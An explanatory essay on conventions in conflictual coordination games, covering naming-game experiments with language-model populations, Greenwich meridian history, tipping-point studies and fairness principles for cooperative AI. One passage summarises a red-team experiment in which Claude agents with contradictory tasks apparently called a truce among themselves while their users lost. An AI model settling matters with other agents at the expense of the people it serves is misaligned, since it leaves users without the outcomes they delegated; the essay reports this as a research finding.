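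The naming game is not a conflictual coordination game, because every agent gets the same payoff whichever letter they all settle on. Every shared letter therefore belongs to every agent's group objective. A model may be more likely to pick some letters than others, but this bias is not a taste in Köster and colleagues' sense, because an agent that tends to pick A loses nothing if everyone settles on Q.

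### How a group can favour a name that its members don't

When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, most chose A at once, and the population always settled on A. But Ashery and colleagues found that a population can also be biased towards a letter that its members didn't initially favour.

When agents chose between the letters M and Q, they showed no significant preference for either in their first meeting. After a success, they repeated the successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and after a failure they switched 97.3 per cent of the time. In the third meeting, agents chose M 84.8 per cent of the time after one particular pair of failed meetings, but chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time after the same two failures with the letters exchanged. M therefore appeared in more successful meetings, which led agents to use it even more.

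This bias appears only in how an agent responds to mixed experience, so testing an agent before it has any history would miss it. The bias could also lead a group to settle on a letter that its members initially disfavour. For example, agents might slightly prefer Q in their first meeting but respond to later failures in a way that favours M.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found such reversals. PNAS published the study in 2026. In an account of the results, NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes three effects of interaction:

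- It can amplify a preference that agents already have.
- It can create a preference in a population of neutral agents.
- It can reverse a preference, so that the population settles on the word its members disfavoured.

In every combination of model and words that Flint and colleagues tested, the outcome became more predictable as the population grew, until it was practically certain. The population size needed for this ranged from two agents to about ten thousand.

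Group size can have such an effect because chance often outweighs a small bias in a small group but rarely does in a large one. Suppose each agent independently chooses M with probability 55 per cent, and the group then adopts whichever letter more agents chose. A group of 25 would adopt M about 69 per cent of the time, and a group of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. In a real naming game, agents also influence each other, which can strengthen or reverse the initial bias. A developer who tests a few agents may therefore misjudge what thousands would do.

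### Groups that are already leaning one way

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) separates an agent's own leaning from its tendency to follow the majority. The study uses the Curie-Weiss model, a relative of the Ising model in which everybody is everybody else's neighbour. In its standard form, an agent chooses A with probability

P(A) = (1 + tanh(*βm* + *h*))/2,

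where *m* is the share of the group at A minus the share at B. The number *β* measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and *h* measures how far it leans towards A when the group is evenly divided.

Let *β* be 2 and *h* be 0.2. If the group is evenly divided, each agent chooses A about 60 per cent of the time. But if almost everyone is already choosing B, about 97 per cent of a large group will stay with B, even though every member leans towards A. If *h* were above about 0.53 with the same *β*, the group could no longer stay with B.

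The researchers estimated these numbers for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, *β* tended to stay the same or rise slightly, while the agents' own leaning tended to weaken. Large groups were therefore at least as likely as smaller ones to get stuck with an opinion their members disfavoured.

This is consistent with Flint and colleagues' finding that large populations are more predictable. Their agents start with no history, so a bias can decide which convention forms. The Curie-Weiss model describes what happens once a majority exists, when a majority for B can sustain itself.

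Following the majority is similar to the conditional preference that sustains a convention, and an agent's leaning looks a little like a taste. But the agents in these groups all lean the same way because they run on the same model, whereas Beth and Stan lean in opposite directions.

### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues also took a population that had long agreed on one of two names and introduced agents that always used the other, whatever their partners did. If this committed group was large enough, everyone else adopted its name. Otherwise, the rest kept the established name and the population stayed mixed. It took a larger committed group to overturn a name that populations tended to favour from the start.

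Short memories are one possible explanation for how a minority of agents could overturn a convention even when every successful match earns the same reward. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever name its last five partners used more often. If a quarter of the population is committed to a new name, about 10 per cent of the other agents will by chance have met it at least three times in their last five interactions. They adopt it, which makes it more common and leads others to adopt it too. In a large population under this rule, a committed share of about 17 per cent is enough to convert everyone.

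The threshold depends on how readily agents abandon the old name. It is about 3 per cent if they switch after encountering the new name in only two of five meetings, and about 40 per cent if they need four of five. These figures describe an invented rule, not the models that Ashery and colleagues tested, but they show how small differences in how agents respond to their history could produce very different thresholds for strong and weak names.

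The committed agents resemble the stubborn players from the previous section, but they have no stake in the result. They follow a fixed instruction and would keep proposing the same name even if it never succeeded. A minority with a real preference would have to decide whether holding out was worth the failed meetings, so these experiments can't show how long such a minority would hold out.

### Giving the agents opposed goals

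A small change to the naming game gives the agents conflicting preferences. Suppose 14 of the 24 agents get 2 points for matching on M and 1 for matching on Q, the other 10 get the reverse, and nobody gets points for a mismatch. As in the 60/40 town, each agent in the minority does better by sticking with Q as long as the rest of the minority does, although all 10 would gain if they switched to M together.

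The existing experiments suggest opposite predictions for this game. If agents repeat what succeeded and switch after a failure, as they did when every match paid the same, their preferences may affect little beyond their first choice, and the population may soon agree. If they insist on their preferred option, as GPT-4 did, the population will stay split and only 49 per cent of meetings will succeed. Agents might repeat a success less readily when the other letter pays more, but Ashery and colleagues' data can't show whether they would.

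Mixing different models would be a less direct test. Populations of different models favour different letters, so a mixed population would contain groups with different biases. But as long as every match gave the same payoff, no group would lose by switching to another group's letter.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published a different kind of experiment in August 2026. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), three identical Claude agents had contradictory tasks on a shared server. The title indicates that the agents called a truce but their users still lost. Another summary of Anthropic's research, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, describes agents as poor at treating each other as peers with their own goals.

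A truce could be a convention among the agents, but whether it is a good one depends on what their users wanted. If the tasks are completely incompatible, there may be no outcome that all the users prefer to a failure to agree. The situation would then be closer to pure conflict than to the game Bach or Stravinsky.

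## Why does a settled convention create tension, and when is it overturned?

Köster and colleagues write that when one colour prevails in the berry game, one group profits more than the others, "causing tension between the groups". Yet the four groups on their yellow map stop fighting. Both can be true, because "tension" can mean a lasting payoff gap, people acting against their own preferences, or open conflict.

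The payoff gap follows from the definition of the game. In a conflictual coordination game, no equilibrium belongs to every group's objective. Whichever equilibrium a population reaches, at least one group therefore gets less than it would at its favourite, and this continues for as long as the convention lasts. (This compares a group's payoff only with what the same group could have had, not with another group's payoff.)

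When the whole population does the same thing, some people act against their own taste. Stan, for example, goes to the Bach concert every evening, although he would choose Stravinsky if he didn't care about company. If the population splits between the two concerts, everyone can follow their own taste, but many pairs fail to coordinate.

A large payoff gap can last a long time without visible conflict, because the people with the best reason to break the convention lose by breaking it on their own. If Stan protests by going to Stravinsky alone, his payoff falls from 1 to 0 and the convention continues.

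### What do the peaceful agents lack?

The 18 agents that would prefer another colour don't try to change the yellow map. People in their position might try, because the agents lack several things that lead people to contest a convention.

The agents can't compare rewards, because each sees only the squares around it and learns only from its own reward. An agent that prefers red never finds out that those that prefer yellow get twice as much. People usually know who benefits from a convention. In Isoni and colleagues' experiment, they readily accepted less than their partner got, but only if no other meeting place would have paid them more. The losers under a convention know that a different convention would have paid them more.

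The agents also give almost no weight to the distant future. Their training discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step, so a berry 100 steps away counts for about a third as much as one eaten now, and a berry 1,000 steps away for less than a twenty-thousandth as much. Most of the benefits of replanting the map would come too late for the agents to value them much, and the map turns yellow again at the start of the next episode.

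The agents also can't plan to act together, because each learns separately and they have no way to agree on when to start replanting. The losers don't all want the same thing, since a change from yellow to red would help six agents, hurt six and leave the other twelve as they were. But this division can't fully explain why the yellow map survives, because it also survives when all 24 agents prefer red. The lack of a joint plan seems more important, and people can remedy that with a meeting or a strike.

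Finally, the agents have no feelings about how others behave. People who resent the inequality may fight the convention, while people who resent breaches of it may defend it. The yellow map therefore shows that self-interest alone can keep the losers from challenging the convention, but not how often it does so among people.

### Why do groups fight before the choice?

People who care about the future have a strong reason to fight over a convention before it settles. Suppose Beth and Stan have no convention yet, and the first concert where they meet will become their permanent convention. Each evening, each of them either insists on their favourite or gives way. If exactly one gives way, they meet, and every evening from then on the one who insisted gets 2 and the one who gave way gets 1. Otherwise they miss each other and try again the next evening.

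The table shows what happens in the equilibrium where both players behave alike. The left column gives the value each player places on an evening, compared with the evening before.

| Value of the next evening | Chance that each gives way | Average number of evenings until they meet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 2.25 |
| 90% | 9% | 6 |
| 99% | 1% | 51 |

The more the players care about the future, the longer they fight. The delay also cancels the expected gain from fighting. In the last row, each player's expected payoff is just under 1 an evening, the same as if they had accepted the other's favourite on the first night.

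The political scientist James Fearon made a similar argument about international agreements in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, because each can punish the other for cheating later. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms will last. In Bach or Stravinsky, nobody wants to cheat once there is a convention, so a long future doesn't help with enforcement and only gives the players more reason to hold out for the convention they prefer.

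The calculation treats Beth and Stan alike, but real opponents usually differ. In *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), Jack Knight argues that many social institutions are by-products of struggles over who gets what. Each side wants a rule that favours it, and the side that would lose less from a breakdown can hold out longer. Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) applies a similar argument to states that wanted common rules for telecommunications but disagreed about which ones. A powerful state may be able to decide who takes part, who moves first or what the others stand to lose.

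Once a convention settles, the winners' advantage is as large as before, but holding out for the other outcome no longer works. In a big town, one person who keeps going to the Stravinsky concert doesn't change anyone's expectations. The losers may therefore stop holding out, even though they like the result no better.

### Why would the losers defend the convention?

Even a settled convention is less secure than it looks from the payoff table when two people expect to meet for years. Stan could stay away from Bach for five evenings to make Beth come to Stravinsky. He would lose 5 points, but if she gave in, he would earn them back over the next five evenings. Beth therefore has a reason to want something besides Stan's short-term interest to keep him coming to Bach.

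In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described *norms of partiality*, which protect an arrangement that favours one party. Her main example is the norms around private property. The favoured party could defend its position by force, but a norm protects it with less effort and less visibly. The arrangement then appears to be a rule that binds everyone, so the disfavoured party seems to be opposing a principle rather than the favoured party.

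This explains what such a norm does for the winners, but not why the losers would accept it. Robert Sugden offered an explanation in his 1986 book on rights and cooperation and restated it in a 2021 article on Hume's theory of justice. People feel resentment when someone harms them by deliberately departing from what they had good reason to expect. Bystanders who follow the same convention sympathise with the person harmed. Conforming therefore comes to feel like an obligation, even if people began doing it out of self-interest.

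In the 60/40 town, where 60 per cent belong to group A and prefer Bach, this mechanism turns members of group B, who prefer Stravinsky, against those in their own group who break the convention. Suppose everyone goes to Bach, and one B starts going to Stravinsky in protest. Whoever was due to meet the protester sits alone and gets 0. Four times in ten, that person is another B, who likes Stravinsky just as much but had come to Bach for company.

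Sugden distinguishes between whether everyone does better under a convention than they would with no rule and whether each person who conforms wants the others to conform too. Only the second matters for resentment. If the whole town goes to Stravinsky, for instance, the As would be better off in the split, where each gets 1.2 instead of 1. But as long as the convention lasts, an A at Stravinsky still wants to find a partner there and will resent one who doesn't come. So the convention can feel obligatory even if most of the town would gain from its collapse.

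The argument is weaker when a breach is plainly a protest. A bystander may decide that the rebel has lost more through years of Bach concerts than anyone else loses through one spoiled evening, and sympathise with the rebel instead. Sugden's mechanism explains why people disapprove of breaches in general, but not whose side they take when the convention itself is in dispute.

### How did Greenwich win, and why did France wait?

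Countries struggled to agree on a line from which to measure longitude, and were still reluctant after one was chosen. Any line from pole to pole would work if everyone used the same one. But a country that switched had to replace its charts, and in the 19th century several countries were proud of the meridian that ran through their own observatory.

Greenwich was already by far the most widely used prime meridian at sea before any vote on a common one. The Greenwich Meridian's *The adoption of a Prime Meridian and the International Meridian Conference* reproduces figures that the Canadian railway engineer Sandford Fleming published in 1879. In these figures, about 65 per cent of the world's ships, with 72 per cent of the tonnage, used Greenwich, while 10 per cent of ships used Paris and 5 per cent used Cadiz.

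In October 1884, delegates from 25 nations met in Washington and agreed that a single prime meridian was desirable. The French asked for a neutral line that would belong to no great nation. The American delegate William Sampson objected that switching away from Greenwich would waste printing plates worth at least ten million dollars, and added that the chosen meridian would no longer be tied to one nation once everybody used it. The French astronomer Jules Janssen complained that the arguments from cost and custom served the majority and left France with the whole burden of change. The neutral line lost by 21 votes to 3.

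The Spectator reported on 18 October that 21 nations had voted for Greenwich and only San Domingo against, while France and Brazil had not voted. A conference in Rome the year before had suggested that Britain might join the international convention on the metre in return for the choice of Greenwich. In Washington, delegates pressed for metric weights and measures, but the British said such a change was hopeless.

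France held out for a long time after the vote:

- In 1891 it replaced local times with Paris time throughout the country, according to Europa Star's *The Mysteries of Time*.
- In 1896 parliament rejected a bill by Gabriel Deville to adopt the Greenwich system, which did not mention the Paris meridian.
- In 1897 Louis Boudenoot proposed to define legal time as Paris mean time minus 9 minutes and 21 seconds, which is Greenwich time without the name.
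- On 9 March 1911 this definition became law, and Poulle (1999) records that it took effect on the night of 10 to 11 March.
- On 1 January 1914 French nautical documents changed to the Greenwich meridian, more than 29 years after the vote.

The wording of the 1911 law supports national pride as an explanation for France's delay, but other countries were slow too. The resolutions were only proposals, and Japan was the only country to do anything substantial about them in the 1880s. Portugal didn't adopt the Greenwich meridian until 1913.

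France could also hold out because French navigators mostly used French charts and shared a meridian with each other. A minority that deals mostly with its own members doesn't need a very strong preference to keep its own convention, and this applied to France as long as its sailors seldom had to exchange positions with foreigners.

Wireless telegraphy gave France more reason to adopt the Greenwich meridian. France wanted to lead in broadcasting time signals and had set up a transmitter on the Eiffel Tower, but ships of other nations could easily use its signals only if they were in Greenwich time. In 1912 the French ship *La Touraine* warned the *Titanic* of ice by telegram, giving times based on Greenwich and longitudes based on Paris. Nobody suggested that this caused the disaster, but it showed how mixed conventions could confuse sailors now that they communicated across the ocean.

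The case also shows that a payoff gap can fade. France had to pay for new charts and accept some loss of prestige, but a French navigator who has only ever used Greenwich would gain nothing by returning to the Paris meridian. Sampson was largely right about this. When the losers' preferences change in this way, the convention stays the same but the players no longer prefer different outcomes.

### When the losers deviate on purpose

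France gave way to a convention that most others already followed. It is harder to explain how the losers under a convention can overturn it. In the standard models, this happens when enough people happen to make mistakes at the same time. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, point out that this is an odd account of social change.

In one model, members of a rich group and a poor group meet and must agree on a contract. The unequal contract pays 2.5 to the rich person and 1 to the poor one, and the equal contract pays 2 to each. If they don't agree, both get nothing. When everybody starts with the unequal contract, a rich person will switch to the equal one only if more than about 56 per cent of the poor demand it (2.5/4.5), but a poor person will switch if more than a third of the rich offer it (1/3). If all mistakes are equally likely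 and the groups are the same size, the move to the equal contract takes the fewest mistakes when just over a third of the rich offer it by accident.

Hwang and colleagues assume instead that people deviate mostly towards the contract that would benefit their own group, so the poor have to bring about equality themselves. With 100 rich people and 300 poor ones, 167 of the poor must deviate to overturn the unequal contract, but only 67 of the rich to overturn the equal one. In the long run, the society therefore spends nearly all its time under the unequal contract, although that contract produces less in total (3.5 instead of 4). With these payoffs, this happens whenever the poor outnumber the rich by more than 1.2 to 1.

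Larger groups are at a disadvantage here because, when each person decides independently, an unusually large share of the group is less likely to rebel on the same day. If each person has a 20 per cent chance of rebelling on a given day, at least six members of a group of ten will rebel about one day in 160. In a group of 30, at least 17 will rebel about one day in 95,000.

This reverses Neary's finding that a group never loses by becoming relatively larger. In Neary's model, a group's members can overturn the convention they prefer by mistake, and a larger group is less likely to do so. When nobody deviates against their own group's interest, that risk disappears and only the difficulty of rebelling matters.

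Information can have a similar effect. If a rich landowner knows how ten tenants behave, six of them must rebel before he changes his terms. If each tenant knows only two landowners, those two can make the tenant give up an equal contract for an unequal one. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain unequal gender norms in places where men meet freely in public and women mostly stay at home.

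Experiments give some support to the assumption that people rebel on purpose. Hwang and colleagues cite Lim and Neary's finding that subjects strayed from their best reply 2.25 per cent of the time when it was also their preferred action, but 20.85 per cent of the time when it wasn't. But this doesn't prove that the subjects wanted to change the convention, since people who are simply more careful when more is at stake would produce a similar pattern.

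The historical evidence is suggestive but mixed. Records from the English village of Holywell-cum-Needingworth show 21 individual refusals to perform labour services between 1288 and 1339, and 191 between 1353 and 1403. The Black Death of 1349 came between those periods. It left fewer serfs, which should make a revolt easier according to the model, but it also made their labour scarcer and more valuable. Hwang and colleagues argue that scarcity alone doesn't explain why serfdom declined a generation later, largely while real wages were falling.

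Hwang and colleagues also discuss the American South, where white citizens in over 100 cities desegregated lunch counters within a year of the first sit-in, several years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. This fits their claim that a practice can collapse before the law changes. But laws and violence had supported segregation, so it was more than a convention, and churches and other organisations had helped prepare the protests. When people can organise, a large group may be at an advantage, because its members no longer depend on chance to act at the same time. Hwang and colleagues deliberately leave such coordination out of their model.

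### How many people does it take?

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a determined minority must be to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online, placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30 and had them play the naming game for money, naming a pictured face in each round. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

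The attempt failed in the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of members. On average, only 6 per cent of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most ordinary members adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

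The results fit a simple model in which people remember about 12 past meetings and choose the name that has worked best in them. In large populations, the model's threshold is 24.3 per cent. Shorter memories lower the threshold and longer ones raise it, though it stays well below half. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not universal.

Another reason not to apply it to conflictual games is that every name in this experiment paid the same, so ordinary members lost nothing by following the confederates. Like the committed agents in populations of language models, the confederates had no stake in the result. A revolt against Bach in the 60/40 town would go differently. If slightly more than a third of the town, all of them Bs, start going to Stravinsky, the remaining Bs will join them. But the As will stay, because most of the town is still at Bach. The town ends up split, and each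 B gets 0.8 instead of the 1 they had before. A minority can thus destroy a convention and end up worse off, as the Bs do here unless they value their own favourite at more than 2.5.

### Why do harmful conventions survive?

A convention can persist even after everyone has stopped wanting it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports an experiment on this with 1,020 students in 54 small societies. In each period, every student met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more for choosing blue, and all the societies settled on it. The students' preferences then switched to green one by one, at random times, until all of them preferred green. While preferences were mixed, the students were playing a conflictual coordination game.

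If two partners chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger the more people had chosen the other colour. The first people to try green therefore paid most. Let *b* be the extra earnings from green, *p* the maximum penalty and *f* the share of people who have already moved. The expected penalty is then higher for green than for blue by *p*(1 − 2*f*), so someone who prefers green gains by following once

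*f* > 1/2 − *b*/(2*p*).

Andreoni and colleagues call the right-hand side the tipping threshold. It isn't comparable with the 25 per cent in Centola and colleagues' experiment, because the threshold includes everybody who has moved, whereas the 25 per cent includes only the people who never give way.

The experiment had nine versions, with six societies in each. Most societies had 20 members, but those in the small version had 10.

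| Version | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Higher benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Standard | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Standard, with a poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Standard, with information about others' preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Standard, in a small society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
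| Standard, with a reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Standard, with faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the standard version, blue survived every time, although the students knew how preferences were changing and how quickly. They knew that most people would soon prefer green, but they still had to decide who would switch first. Ignorance of what others want often explains why an unpopular norm survives, but it can't be the main explanation here.

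Some people will move before the threshold is reached if they expect this to speed up the change. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that the average student expected to bring the change forward by 1.73 rounds. By their formula, such a student would move once 31 per cent of the others had moved in the standard version, but would be willing to go first in the 30 per cent version. This is why a moderate difference between the thresholds could determine whether the change failed completely or fully succeeded.

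When the students could set the penalty themselves, the penalties rose over time, although lower ones could have helped solve the problem by reducing the loss from leaving blue. Students were especially likely to raise the penalty after losing from a mismatch themselves, even though the next person penalized might be someone else. This reaction looks much like the resentment Sugden describes, and it protected a convention that by then harmed everyone.

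Most of the students who led the change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, even in societies where the change succeeded. They tended to dislike conforming and to be more willing to take risks.

The poll was much more effective than the reward for early movers. It took place in period 14, when a clear majority was likely to prefer green. It changed neither the benefit nor the penalty, but it gave everyone a reason to expect that the others would move too. The reward produced more early movers in all six societies, but half of them failed to reach the threshold, perhaps because the reward did nothing for the slightly more cautious people who had to follow. Faster feedback reduced the number of attempts, since the first people to try green learned at once that almost nobody had joined them.

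The same problem may occur outside the laboratory. Köster and colleagues mention that people stay on a dominant social media app after it fills up with advertisements, and attribute this to habit. Habit probably plays a part, but a user with no habits would also hesitate to leave alone, because their friends would still be on the old app. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler note in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary of their work, that it is hard to tell from a norm whether it still reflects what people want.

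Anticonformists may help a society abandon a convention that no longer suits it. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* (2024) compares people who always oppose the status quo with people who ignore others and choose what they like best. In its model, a population follows its changing preferences much better with anticonformists, even with only about half as many of them as of the people who ignore others. Anticonformists start to leave the old convention before it has become bad for them, so others have someone to join when their own preferences change. But they oppose good conventions as readily as bad ones, and where players prefer different outcomes, they would turn against whichever group's preferred convention had just won.

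## Can a convention be fair to both sides?

Beth and Stan can split the advantage of a convention by letting a shared coin toss decide each evening or by taking turns. Either way, each averages a payoff of 1.5 an evening.

A coin toss works even if the players meet only once. Both must see the same result and trust that neither could influence it. The toss is fair only beforehand, since afterwards one of them gets their second choice. If they toss again every evening, each gets their first choice about half the time over time. If a single toss picks a convention for good, as a toss between Greenwich and Paris would have done, the loser always gets their second choice.

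Taking turns needs no random device, but the players have to meet repeatedly and remember whose turn it is. They also need some patience, because one of them has to wait. Suppose they start with Bach, and each evening matters 90 per cent as much to them as the one before. Beth's weighted average payoff is then 1.53 and Stan's is 1.47. If each evening matters only half as much as the one before, the averages are 1.67 and 1.33.

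Players who take turns getting their preferred outcome don't need patience to keep to the arrangement, because each turn is an equilibrium, so neither player gains by deviating alone. People who take turns doing each other favours, by contrast, are tempted to stop after receiving one.

Neither method suits a convention that is expensive to change. A navy, for example, can't replace its charts every year to alternate between two prime meridians. But each side can get its preferred convention on a different issue. The conference in Rome suggested such a trade by linking the choice of Greenwich to Britain's joining the convention on the metre.

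### Who goes first?

Taking turns leaves a smaller conflict, because each player wants their favourite outcome first. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, considers how two players could settle this if nothing in the game distinguishes them. Each can either insist on their own favourite or give way, and they coordinate if one insists and the other gives way. Under a theory that treats the players alike, both must use the same strategy, and in a single round the only equilibrium where they do is the mixed one.

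If the game is repeated, the players can randomise until, by chance, one insists on their favourite and the other gives way. Their histories then differ, and they can follow a rule that uses this difference to determine who gets their favourite next. If they first meet at Bach, they keep going there under what Bhaskar calls the *bourgeois* rule, but go to Stravinsky the next evening under the *egalitarian* rule.

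If both players liked the two concerts equally, the two rules would be equally good. The players would then have to coordinate on a rule, which is no easier than coordinating on a concert. Bhaskar makes this objection to an earlier theory by Crawford and Haller, who suggested that players could use either rule. But even a slight conflict of interest makes the egalitarian rule better for both players. The table applies Bhaskar's analysis to two evenings that matter equally, with the usual payoffs of 2 and 1. If the players miss each other on the first evening, they randomise again on the second.

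| Rule after a first meeting | Chance that each insists on the first evening | Chance of meeting on the first evening | Expected total for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (randomise again) | 67% | 44% | 1.33 |
| Stay at the same concert | 71% | 41% | 1.62 |
| Switch to the other concert | 50% | 50% | 1.83 |

If the players will keep going to the concert where they first meet, the first evening decides both, so each has more reason to insist on their favorite. If they will switch concerts on the second evening, each gets 3 in total whichever concert comes first, so neither has any reason to insist.

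In longer games, the number of best rules depends on how patient the players are. When the number of evenings is finite and each matters less than the one before, there is a single best rule for almost every degree of patience. When the game never ends and each evening matters at most half as much as the one before, the single best rule is that whoever wins the first evening gives way on every later one. (At half, the later evenings are together worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, as much as the first.) If the players are more patient than that, infinitely many rules divide the gains exactly equally, so the players can't use their payoffs to choose among them.

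Real players may find this choice easier than Bhaskar supposes, because he lets them choose between rules only by payoff. Strict alternation is not one of his exactly equal rules, since whoever goes first keeps a small advantage. If each evening matters 90 per cent as much as the one before, this advantage is about half a point out of a total of about 15. Most people would probably accept it in return for a rule everybody knows. The random start also lowers payoffs. Over two evenings, each player expects 1.83 points even under the better rule, compared with 3 if they can toss a coin before the first concert.

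### Do people take turns?

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called the Battle of the Exes, which Hawkins and Goldstone used in 2016 to test turn-taking. Two players want to avoid each other, but both prefer the same option. In the paper's version, if they choose different options, the player with the better one gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they choose the same option, both get nothing.

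In one version of the experiment, the players chose at the same time. In the other, they moved towards their destinations and could watch each other approach before committing. People took turns considerably more often when they could watch each other, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

This game rewards players for choosing different options, whereas Beth and Stan want to choose the same one. With two players, only the labels differ, since taking the better option corresponds to insisting and taking the worse one to giving way. Watching each other could help Beth and Stan for the same reason, since Stan can still turn round if he sees Beth heading for Bach. But people don't always play games with the same payoffs the same way, so the result might be weaker with concerts. With more players, the games themselves differ, because a whole town can attend one concert but a third ex would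 have no free option left.

### How can an observer detect turn-taking?

Total payoffs don't show whether players took turns, because they leave out the order of events. GPT-4's failure to alternate was easy to see only because its partner followed a fixed pattern.

Papadopoulos and colleagues propose six scores that take order into account, for games in which *n* agents compete for one prize in each round. The scores are calculated over every stretch of *n* consecutive rounds and reach 1 if each agent wins exactly once in every stretch. One of them, EALT, multiplies the number of rounds in a stretch with a single winner by the number of different agents who reached the prize, divides by *n*², and averages the results across stretches.

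The table compares EALT with two ordinary scores for two agents. Efficiency is the share of the available reward that the agents collect. Fairness is the fewest wins by any agent divided by the most, counting only agents who have won at least once. The row for random agents comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues' simulations, and the other rows follow from the definitions.

| Who wins over 100 rounds | Efficiency | Fairness | EALT |
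|---|---|---|---|
| The agents alternate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One wins the first 50, the other the last 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| One wins every round | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both act at random (10,000 rounds) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

A complete monopoly gets a perfect fairness score because the calculation leaves out the agent who never wins. Including that agent would fix this case, but in larger groups the score would then be 0 whenever one agent never won, however evenly the others shared.

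EALT measures regularity, which is not quite the same as fairness. If two agents settled every round by flipping a fair coin that both could see, their EALT would average only 0.75, because the same agent would often win twice in a row. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that some less regular sequences are also fair to every agent, and recommend reporting the new scores alongside the old ones.

They tested their scores on groups of two to ten agents in the Honey-Jar Game. An agent who reaches the jar alone gets a reward of 100. If several but not all of the agents arrive together, each gets a small fixed reward, and if all of them do, none gets a reward. The agents used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action leads to in each situation.

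The agents did worse than chance at taking turns. Among agents who could remember the last winner, pairs had an EALT of 0.51, against 0.65 for random play, and groups of five had 0.10, against 0.41. Even a monopoly would score 0.20 in a group of five, so these agents must often have collided at the jar. Yet the lowest-earning agent in the groups of five got 96 per cent as much reward as the highest-earning one.

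Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the agents remembered too little to know whose turn it was. But the last winner's identity is enough for a fixed rotation, in which the second agent always follows the first, the third follows the second, and so on. Their other explanations are more convincing. Giving way brings a reward only several rounds later, and the other agents keep changing their behaviour in the meantime. (They also tested agents without any memory of earlier rounds. Since every round starts from the same position, such agents couldn't alternate with any fixed policy, although the paper says they could.)

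The result applies to simple learners in the Honey-Jar Game, which makes turn-taking especially hard. An agent who lets another have the jar gets nothing in that round, whereas Stan still gets 1 at Bach. The Honey-Jar Game is therefore not a conflictual coordination game, and agents who fail to take turns in it might still learn to alternate between concerts.

### What if the sides disagree about what is fair?

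Equal turns look fair to Beth and Stan because their payoffs mirror each other. It is less obvious what would be fair in the 60/40 town. Equal turns would give everyone 1.5 an evening. The majority might argue that the town should go to Bach on 60 per cent of evenings, since 60 per cent of the people prefer it. This would give each member of the majority 1.6 and each member of the minority 1.4. Both proposals are impartial in a sense, because equal turns treat the two groups equally and proportional turns give every person's preference the same weight.

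Unequal payoffs can cause the same trouble between two people. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Stan gets 1 at Bach and 2 at Stravinsky, as before, but Beth now gets 4 at Bach and 2 at Stravinsky. They still get nothing if they go to different concerts.

| Arrangement | Beth | Stan | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
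|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| A fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Bach maximises the total payoff, while Stravinsky maximises the payoff of the worse-off player and also gives both players the same amount. The fair coin maximises the product of the two payoffs, a criterion that John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950. Each choice follows a recognised principle, so Beth and Stan could both be trying to be fair and still go to different concerts.

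These principles also differ in how they treat the payoff numbers. If payoffs represent only each player's own preferences, we can double all of Stan's without changing anything real. But doubling them would make the totals for Bach and Stravinsky equal, and the coin would become the best arrangement for the worse-off player. Nash's criterion would still select the fair coin. This is a good reason to prefer Nash's criterion when we can't compare how much an evening means to different people, but the criterion is less attractive when we can.

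Stastny and colleagues call a conflict between such principles *normative disagreement*. They were concerned about companies that train AI agents separately and then let them interact. In their experiments, agents trained to cooperate usually succeeded with unfamiliar partners in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate. In repeated play of the concert game above, they did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners that followed the same principle, and much worse with partners that followed a different one.

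Some agents also treated a different idea of fairness as cheating. In one game, two players had to work together to collect certain coins. Doing this every time gave the highest combined total but favoured one player. A player who cared about equality would sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a separate coin instead. An agent trained to maximise the total treated this as cheating and punished it.

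As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. If an agent's partner seemed to follow a different principle, the agent drew again from its own list. It punished the partner only if a difference in principles didn't explain the partner's behaviour. The agents then failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principle in common.

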